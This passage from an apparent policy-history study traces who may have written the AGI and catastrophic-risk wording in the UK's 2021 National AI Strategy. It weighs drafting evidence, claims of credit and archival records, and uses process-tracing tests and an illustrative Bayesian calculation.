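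The remaining possibility is that the wording came from officials who already took AGI seriously. The tone of the introduction fits this, because the writer addresses the science fiction objection before anyone has raised it, as if expecting colleagues to laugh. The footnotes also look more like one person's reading than a campaign's briefing. They cite neither *Future Proof* nor *The Precipice*, though both were available, and a lobbyist's draft would probably have cited at least one of them.

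But an official with these views might not have been independent of the campaigners. Dannreuther and Hilton were both former civil servants who had set up networks that officials could join. Someone could have come across the argument through one of these networks, a friend or a reading group, and then brought it into the Office for AI without a meeting or submission. A search for letters and minutes would miss that kind of influence.

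### Traces of drafting in the text

Pillar 3 begins with a list of six ways in which the government would achieve its aims on governance, including a framework for regulation, technical standards and the public sector setting a good example. Each one matches a part of the chapter that follows, but the chapter's last part, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", is not in the list. The diagram of the strategy's intended results also omits long-term safety, although it includes national security. Officials may have added the section after they had settled the structure, or they may have considered it too minor to list from the start.

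The summary table and the list in Pillar 3 word the two actions on long-term safety differently. Preventing a catastrophe, the aim in the list, is more ambitious than mitigating one, the aim in the table, so an editor may have softened one version or strengthened the other.

Horizon scanning appears only in the table. Whoever compiled the table may have been condensing the promise on page 60 to monitor progress in AI more precisely, which never became a numbered action. The phrase may also have come from the AI Council. One of the council's aims, set out in a slide presentation, was to "horizon scan for new AI technologies, applications and their impact". The campaigners had asked for horizon scanning too, but an official at the council's secretariat would have seen the phrase in the council's own terms of reference.

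Mismatches like these run through the document. In the table, officials promised to work out the role of data protection in AI governance and to develop a single approach to international AI activity, but neither promise appears in that form among Pillar 3's ten actions. On algorithmic transparency, the government commits in the list to developing a standard, but in the table only to an analysis "with a view to" one. The differences over catastrophic risk look like the result of one or two people summarising the same chapter twice, and aren't evidence of a struggle over AGI.

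It is unclear from the wording whether one person or several wrote the passages on AGI. Officials wrote of "non-human-aligned systems" in the introduction and "non-aligned" AGI on page 60, which might mean two writers, but the unusual phrase "more general AI" appears in both places, so one person may have written both. The introduction also contains both the careful sentence about concern in the field and the remark about a system that "wakes up". Perhaps a believer wrote the first and a sceptical colleague added the second, or perhaps a single writer wanted to sound relaxed.

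The PDF carries the label "Version 1.2", while the web page has no version number. The UK government's publication page records only the first release and an infographic added in December 2022, so it gives no explanation for the label. The two texts differ in small ways:

| Passage | PDF, version 1.2 | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Period for medium-term actions | Next 6 months | Next 6 to 12 months |
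| Definition of AI | Tasks "normally requiring" human intelligence | Tasks "normally performed by" human intelligence |
| Questions raised by a system's autonomy | Liability and fairness | Liability, assurance and fairness |
| Summary table on international governance | Includes investment in the Global Partnership on AI | Omits this entry |
| Number of footnotes | 56 | 54 |

The PDF has the smoother definition and the fuller table, so it may be the later text. If so, officials had finished the revision by the day of the launch, when AIhub's *UK launches national AI strategy* (2021) linked to both the PDF and the web page. The summary by techUK (2021) already gave six months for medium-term actions, as the PDF does. The label could be an internal number that nobody removed.

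The AGI passages, including their footnotes, are the same in the PDF and the web page, and so are the two versions of the catastrophic-risk action. Officials must therefore have settled that wording before the two texts diverged. That could have been in July, after weeks of argument, or on the afternoon before publication.

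## Testing the claim that these groups shaped the wording

The government published the AGI passages without naming who wrote them. Since then a former Downing Street adviser has said that he wrote the whole strategy, and a supporter of the campaigners has credited *Future Proof*. Neither offered proof. Both could be partly right, because the adviser may have read the report or known the people behind it.

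### Who has claimed credit

The most direct claim of the campaigners' influence came from a contributor to an online discussion among effective altruists. Somebody had asked for concrete cases in which people like them had reduced existential risk, to help persuade a sceptical friend, which encouraged favourable answers. The contributor replied that *Future Proof* had influenced British policy at the highest level and gave the strategy's section on AGI as an example. The contributor cited no meeting, date or official, so the claim rested on the resemblance between the report and the strategy and the order in which they came out.

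The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has been more careful about claiming influence. Its spring 2024 web page, *Our Work*, lists *Future Proof* among its past work, along with evidence the centre sent to a government review of computing power in August 2022, but does not mention the National AI Strategy. However, the page is mostly a list of briefings and submissions, so it had no obvious place for a claim about results.

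Founders Pledge published a profile of CLTR in August 2023 that recommended it to donors. The charity also funds the think tank, so it has good reason to be generous about it. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes CLTR and praises research that "translates into actionable government strategies", but does not name any of the strategies. Praise this general from a funder is weak evidence. CLTR also had other donors to impress, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it more than $2.8 million by June 2022 and also paid for the parliamentary group.

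Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh seem to have worked from the strategy's summary when they issued their statement on its release, as most outsiders would in the first few days. They welcomed the promise to work with leading researchers to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", which is the wording of the summary table at the front, not of the numbered action on page 61. They also praised the commitment on horizon scanning, which appears only in the table, and they did not mention AGI. Somebody who had helped to write page 60 would probably have quoted it, although a busy person might copy from the table anyway.

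### The adviser who says he wrote the strategy

Logan Graham was a special adviser to Boris Johnson from July 2020 to July 2022. Special advisers are political appointees who, unlike the civil servants they work with, do not have to be impartial. In the CV he gave the US House of Representatives for a hearing, Graham (2025) says that he "conceived of and wrote the UK National AI Strategy" and that he was the Prime Minister's lead adviser on AI at the time. By the time of the hearing, he ran the team at Anthropic, an American AI company, that tests whether its models could threaten national security.

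There are good reasons to take Graham's claim seriously. He was in Downing Street for the whole period of drafting, and his doctorate was in machine learning, so he could have written the technical passages without help. His CV lists other achievements in AI policy, including starting a review of computing power, setting up a programme to recruit AI talent, and winning extra money for master's and doctoral courses, and all three subjects are in the strategy. He also made the claim in a public document, where former colleagues could contradict it.

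But people often leave out their collaborators when they list shared work on a CV. The AI Council had made a national strategy the central request of its January 2021 Roadmap. Hall, a member of the council, credited the strategy to the Office for AI "working with us and others". Graham also lists establishing a British science agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview with another adviser, James Phillips, says that Phillips helped to create it. Neither account contradicts Graham's, but "wrote" could mean that he drafted every page or that he set the outline and rewrote what officials sent him.

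Graham mentions neither AGI nor any of the campaigning groups. If he did write the sentence on page 60, other departments would have found it harder to remove because he was the Prime Minister's adviser. That would help to explain how an unusual sentence got through clearance.

Graham also had links to the campaigners. He studied at Oxford from 2015 to 2020, while FHI was there, though he was in the engineering department. In 2020 he was among the more than fifty people who wrote *Toward trustworthy AI development*, a report on how AI companies could make claims about their systems that outsiders could check. His co-authors included Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, Dafoe and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung. The report recommended that governments fund more computing power for academics so that universities could test companies' claims. Graham had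 therefore put his name to one of *Future Proof*'s main requests more than a year before its publication.

The publication had fifty-odd authors, some of whom may never have spoken to each other, and it was about the conduct of AI developers, not AGI. Still, the man who says he wrote the strategy had worked on it with several of the people whose influence is in question. He could therefore have received their ideas without a formal meeting and known their views without reading *Future Proof*.

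Phillips joined Downing Street in April 2020, a few months after finishing a doctorate in neuroscience. He described a different source of concern in The Spectator Australia's *Mind games* (2023), recalling that his team often spoke to researchers at technology companies who believed they were much closer to superintelligent AI than people were saying in public. He said some were frightened and did not know how to control what they were building.

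Phillips did not date these conversations. He called himself one of Dominic Cummings's "weirdos and misfits", and Cummings left in November 2020, so some of them may have happened before the government announced a strategy. In that case, people close to the Prime Minister had heard the argument about uncontrollable AI from company staff before *Future Proof* existed. Phillips also used the article, written just before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, to argue for regulation, proposing limits on the computing power companies use in training and "kill switches" for dangerous models. His memory of 2020 may have sharpened once the subject became prominent.

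The company researchers also had some ties to the campaigners. Leung was advising OpenAI when she contributed to *Future Proof*, and people who worked on safety at AI companies commonly knew Bostrom's arguments.

Later careers can make the network look more powerful in 2021 than it was. Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2025 and reports directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. That is far better access than any campaigner is known to have had in 2021, but her appointment is not evidence about how the strategy was drafted.

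### Comparing *Future Proof* with the strategy

With so little testimony, the case that the campaigners shaped the wording depends mainly on how closely the documents match. *Future Proof* asked the government to build extreme risks into "its upcoming AI strategy". The table compares the five requests in the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, and the request for computing power in its research chapter, with the nearest promises the UK government made.

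| Request in *Future Proof* | Nearest passage in the strategy | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Create public capacity to track progress in AI (£600,000 a year) | A "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI"; horizon scanning for AI safety | Close in aim, with no budget or named body |
| Bring technical experts into government (£1.5 million a year) | Evaluate technical expertise in government as part of assessing long-term risk | Partial: an evaluation and no new posts |
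| Provide free computing power for safety research and socially useful work (£35 million a year) | Review Britain's computing needs; evaluate "the value of research infrastructure" | Partial: the review is for innovation and commerce |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | None | No match |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives (£200,000 a year) | None; the plan for AI assurance concerns audits, standards and certification | No match |
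| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None; the ministry would publish its own approach to AI | No match |

The three requests with no match in the 2021 strategy all concern defence, at least in part. *Future Proof* justified stress-testing largely by the government's plans to use AI in the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence was writing a separate AI strategy, so the Office for AI had a good reason to leave these subjects out whether or not anyone there had read the report. The ministry published its strategy in June 2022 and promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever use Britain made of AI in its strategic systems. That promise is weaker than *Future Proof*'s request, but it shows that the government dealt with the subject elsewhere. The three gaps are therefore poor evidence against influence on the 2021 text.

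The matches are also weaker evidence of influence than they look in a table, since these are obvious things to ask of any AI policy. Both documents give the speed of progress as the reason for monitoring, but it is hard to think of another.

Where officials put two of these promises is stronger evidence. In Action 9 they made technical expertise and research infrastructure part of assessing long-term AI safety. Most people would treat computing power as a matter of economic growth, as officials did in Pillar 1. Existential-risk researchers had a particular reason to treat it as a safety matter, because they thought universities could not study or check the most powerful systems without it. A few months earlier, Ord's proposal for an AI risk unit had grouped monitoring, expertise and computing power in the same way.

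This grouping is the best textual evidence that the campaigners' ideas reached the drafters. But it fits Ord's working paper at least as well as it fits *Future Proof*, and Graham had already endorsed a similar argument for academic computing in 2020.

*Future Proof* also called for more public money for AI safety research. The nearest promise in the strategy is that a new research programme's "emphasis on AI theory will support safety", which presents safety as a benefit of research that officials wanted for other reasons. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord had proposed a special unit inside UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, to commission work on risks from AI and biology. The strategy's programme was meant to align funding across UK Research and Innovation, but it did not include such a unit.

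### The words themselves

The AI chapter of *Future Proof* does not use the term AGI. It uses the phrase "human-level AI that is not aligned with human objectives and values", while the strategy uses "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and "more general AI". Both documents use the idea of alignment, which was standard among AI safety researchers by 2021, but they share no unusual phrase.

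Some of the campaigners' other documents are closer to the strategy's wording. Price's 2016 evidence to MPs mentioned AGI and asked for a body to look at the long-term future of AI. Hilton's 2019 notes are the closest. In *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, he named AGI, wrote of "extreme risk", and described a superintelligent system that is not "aligned with human goals". The first two of his seven principles were recognition and responsibility, meaning that a government should acknowledge the danger and then give someone the job of dealing with it. On page 60 of the strategy, officials acknowledged the danger of non-aligned AGI and gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating assessments.

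Hilton's other principles were research, a system for recording accidents, regulation, resilience, and help protecting AI companies' secrets. The strategy has something on research, regulation and resilience, mostly for other purposes, and nothing comparable on recording accidents.

Yet Hilton did not post these notes until December 2022, so unless he had made the same points to officials in conversation, they had no effect on the strategy. They still match it about as well as *Future Proof* does. Two lists of sensible, general proposals on the same subject will overlap a good deal even if neither author has seen the other's.

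Hilton also wrote that in 2018 the Lords committee on AI had endorsed CSER's evidence on cybersecurity, dual-use technology and a possible AI arms race, but had "stop[ped] short" of recognising the risks from superintelligence. The campaigners' nearer-term arguments had thus appeared in an official report three years before the strategy. Their argument about AGI had been harder to get into official documents, so its appearance in the 2021 strategy needs more explanation than the reference to "dual-use threats" that accompanies it.

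### The four tests

Political scientists use process tracing to study single events, where there is no comparison group. A researcher works out what traces a cause would have left, looks for them, and asks whether some other cause would have left the same ones. In 1997 the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted these checks into four kinds, which a detective story illustrates well:

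- A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that is only somewhat more likely if the claim is true. A suspect who needed money is a little more suspicious than one who did not.
- A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. A suspect who was abroad on the night of the burglary is innocent, but thousands of innocent people were in town.
- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would hardly ever exist if the claim were false. Stolen jewellery under the suspect's bed nearly settles the matter, but a thief could easily have hidden it elsewhere, so an empty bedroom proves little.
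- A doubly decisive test combines the last two. Clear film from the only camera in the room convicts one suspect and clears the others.

The claim on trial is that somebody from the four groups, or something they wrote, led the drafters to include the AGI wording.

Timing is a hoop test, because a cause has to come before its effect. The groups pass it easily, since they had been making the argument to Parliament for five years. *Future Proof* passes less easily. It appeared at the start of June 2021, when officials were still gathering views through an AI Council survey that stayed open until 20 June. But the public record does not show when the AGI passages entered the draft. If they were already there in May, *Future Proof* cannot be their source, although Price's evidence or Ord's book could be.

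Access is also a hoop test, because the groups could have shaped the wording only if they could reach whoever drafted it, directly or in print. Whittlestone had advised the Office for AI, Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office, and Graham had co-authored work with several CSER and Oxford researchers. The groups pass again, but so do DeepMind, whose chief executive advised the Office for AI, and the members of the AI Council. Access would be smoking-gun evidence only with a dated email or meeting about the draft, and none is public.

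Shared wording can be smoking-gun evidence of influence when one text copies another's oddities, such as one of *Future Proof*'s cost estimates or an idiosyncratic definition. The strategy contains neither. The grouping in Action 9 is unusual enough to count as some evidence, but several people could have thought of it, so it remains weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence.

The claim is weakest on testimony. For the government's promise to review its assessment of risks, the parliamentary group had an email sent beforehand and a letter of thanks sent afterwards. Neither it nor the other groups have anything similar for AI. The lack of a thank-you letter matters little, because officials seldom write such letters and recipients seldom publish them. The groups' own silence counts more against the claim, because they depended on donors and university assessors who wanted evidence of influence.

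There are two reasons not to give that silence too much weight. An adviser who hopes to be invited back may keep quiet about helping with a draft. The groups also shared so many people that silence from all of them is little stronger as evidence than silence from one. If Hilton, Ord and Mercer had all missed the same private conversation, none of them could have reported it.

### The rivals under the same tests

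Process tracing is fair only if it applies the same tests to rival explanations. Among these, Russell's influence has the strongest written evidence. The footnotes to his article and book are smoking-gun evidence that whoever wrote the introduction used his work. But page 60 has no footnotes, and officials sometimes look for a reference after they have written the sentence.

Graham passes the hoop tests, since he was in office at the right time and had the authority to propose wording. He states on his CV that he wrote the strategy. This would come close to a smoking gun if he had nothing to gain from the claim. It is weaker on a CV, but still more than anyone else has offered. In November 2022, fourteen months after the strategy came out, he joined Anthropic, which was known for its concern about dangerous AI. This is a straw in the wind, making it somewhat more likely that he already took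 AGI seriously in 2021, although he could have become interested while working on the strategy.

Hassabis had access, but no testimony or distinctive wording connects him to the passages. The evidence for the security agencies' influence is a footnote citing GCHQ's paper and the lines about national security, which fit the agencies' interests better than the sentence on AGI does.

Some of these explanations are compatible with the campaigners' influence. If Graham wrote the sentence because someone at FHI had convinced him while he was at Oxford, the campaigners still caused it. If he took the idea from a textbook or from worried staff at an AI company, the campaigners had no part in it, however many of them he knew. His CV, even if accurate, doesn't show where he got the idea, which is the harder half of the question.

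### Updating the odds, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change somebody's mind. It works with odds. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50 percent, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75 percent. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

The evidence is the textual match between the campaigners' requests and the strategy. All the numbers in the example are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of what happened in 2021.

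A reader might start at even odds that the campaigners influenced the drafters, and think that if they did, there was a 60 percent chance of a text that matched their requests this well. To update her odds, she also needs to estimate how likely the officials were to write such a text without the campaigners.

| What she assumes about the officials | Chance of the match without the campaigners | Ratio | Probability of influence afterwards |
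|---|---|---|---|
| They had no prior interest in AGI | 10 percent | 6 | 86 percent |
| They already shared the campaigners' views | 50 percent | 1.2 | 55 percent |
| She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they already shared them | 34 percent | 1.76 | 64 percent |

In the first row, the match looks like strong evidence, because indifferent officials would rarely have written anything like this wording. In the second row, the same match is almost worthless as evidence, because officials who had read Russell or listened to frightened company researchers might well have written the same text without prompting from these groups.

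The third row is a weighted average for a reader who does not know whether the officials were sympathetic or indifferent. If the campaigners had no influence, there is a 60 percent chance of sympathetic officials, who produce the match half the time, and a 40 percent chance of indifferent ones, who produce it a tenth of the time. The overall chance of a match without influence is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Dividing 0.6 by 0.34 gives 1.76.

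She can then account for the groups not having claimed credit. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that they would claim none if they had influenced the text, and a 95 percent chance if they had not. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. Multiplying 1.76 by 0.53 gives odds of about 0.93 to 1, or 48 percent, so the two pieces of evidence roughly cancel out.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A reader who thinks outside groups seldom shape government drafts might start at 20 percent. The match would raise her estimate to 31 percent, and the silence would then lower it to 19.

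One direct record would be much stronger evidence than any of this. Suppose an email turned up in which an official thanked Ord for suggesting the line on AGI. If such an email had a 20 percent chance of existing and surfacing if there had been influence, and a 0.5 percent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 40, and the first reader's estimate would rise from 48 percent to 97 percent.

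The result of this calculation depends on how its categories are defined. In this example, an official who became worried about AGI after reading Bostrom years earlier counts as someone who "already shared" the campaigners' views, so the calculation treats slow, indirect influence as no influence at all. Someone who wanted to credit FHI with changing the intellectual climate would have to define the claim differently and choose new numbers. They would also need evidence of how officials came to hold their views, which a comparison of documents from 2021 could not provide.

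### The records that could settle it

The best evidence would be two successive drafts, one without the AGI sentence and one with it, together with the email sent between them. These would identify the person who added the sentence and rule out the others. But the email might show only that Graham or an official had sent the new text, not who had suggested it to them.

The government has published the strategy in two slightly different versions, a summary of the AI Council's survey, a press release and a ministerial statement. There seem to be no published drafts or minutes about the AGI wording, and no published reply to a freedom of information request that explains where it came from.

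Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so these can be checked for meetings between Kwarteng, Dowden or Dorries and any of the campaigners. An entry usually gives only the name of the organisation and a few words on the subject. Special advisers have to declare gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior figures in the media, but not ordinary meetings with academics or think tanks. If Graham had talked to Ord or Whittlestone about the draft in 2021, no published list would have recorded it. A lack of listed meetings with ministers would therefore be only weak evidence that the campaigners did not shape the wording.

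Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a department for its records and should normally get an answer within twenty working days. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over AI policy in 2023 and probably holds the Office for AI's papers. Downing Street's would be with the Cabinet Office. A requester would face several obstacles:

- Departments can withhold papers about the formulation of policy, although they have to weigh the public interest in releasing them.
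- Information from GCHQ and the other security agencies is exempt outright, which matters because officials wrote part of page 60 with national security in mind.
- A central department can refuse a request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, so "everything about AGI" would probably fail.

A narrow request would have a better chance, such as one for the earliest draft that contains the words "Artificial General Intelligence", the email that accompanied it, and any comments on that section from July to September 2021. The argument for secrecy has also weakened, because it rests mainly on officials' need to develop policy in private, and they finished this policy five years ago. Anyone who is refused can appeal to the Information Commissioner.

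Without a successful request, historians will have to wait for the files to reach the National Archives. The Public Records Act gives departments twenty years to transfer the records they choose to preserve, so files that closed in 2021 are due by the end of 2041. The law dates a file by its latest paper, so if the Office for AI kept adding to the same file until 2023, the 2021 drafts could stay closed until 2043. Departments can also get permission to keep sensitive papers for longer. They preserve only a small share of what they produce, and early drafts are among the first things a records officer might throw away.

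Asking the people involved would be quicker. Graham could say whether he wrote the AGI sentence himself and what he had been reading, and Whittlestone could say when she advised the Office for AI and on what. But emails from the summer of 2021 would be more reliable, because Graham and Whittlestone would be recalling a few lines from five years ago, and anyone who now works on AI has a reason to remember having worried about AGI early.
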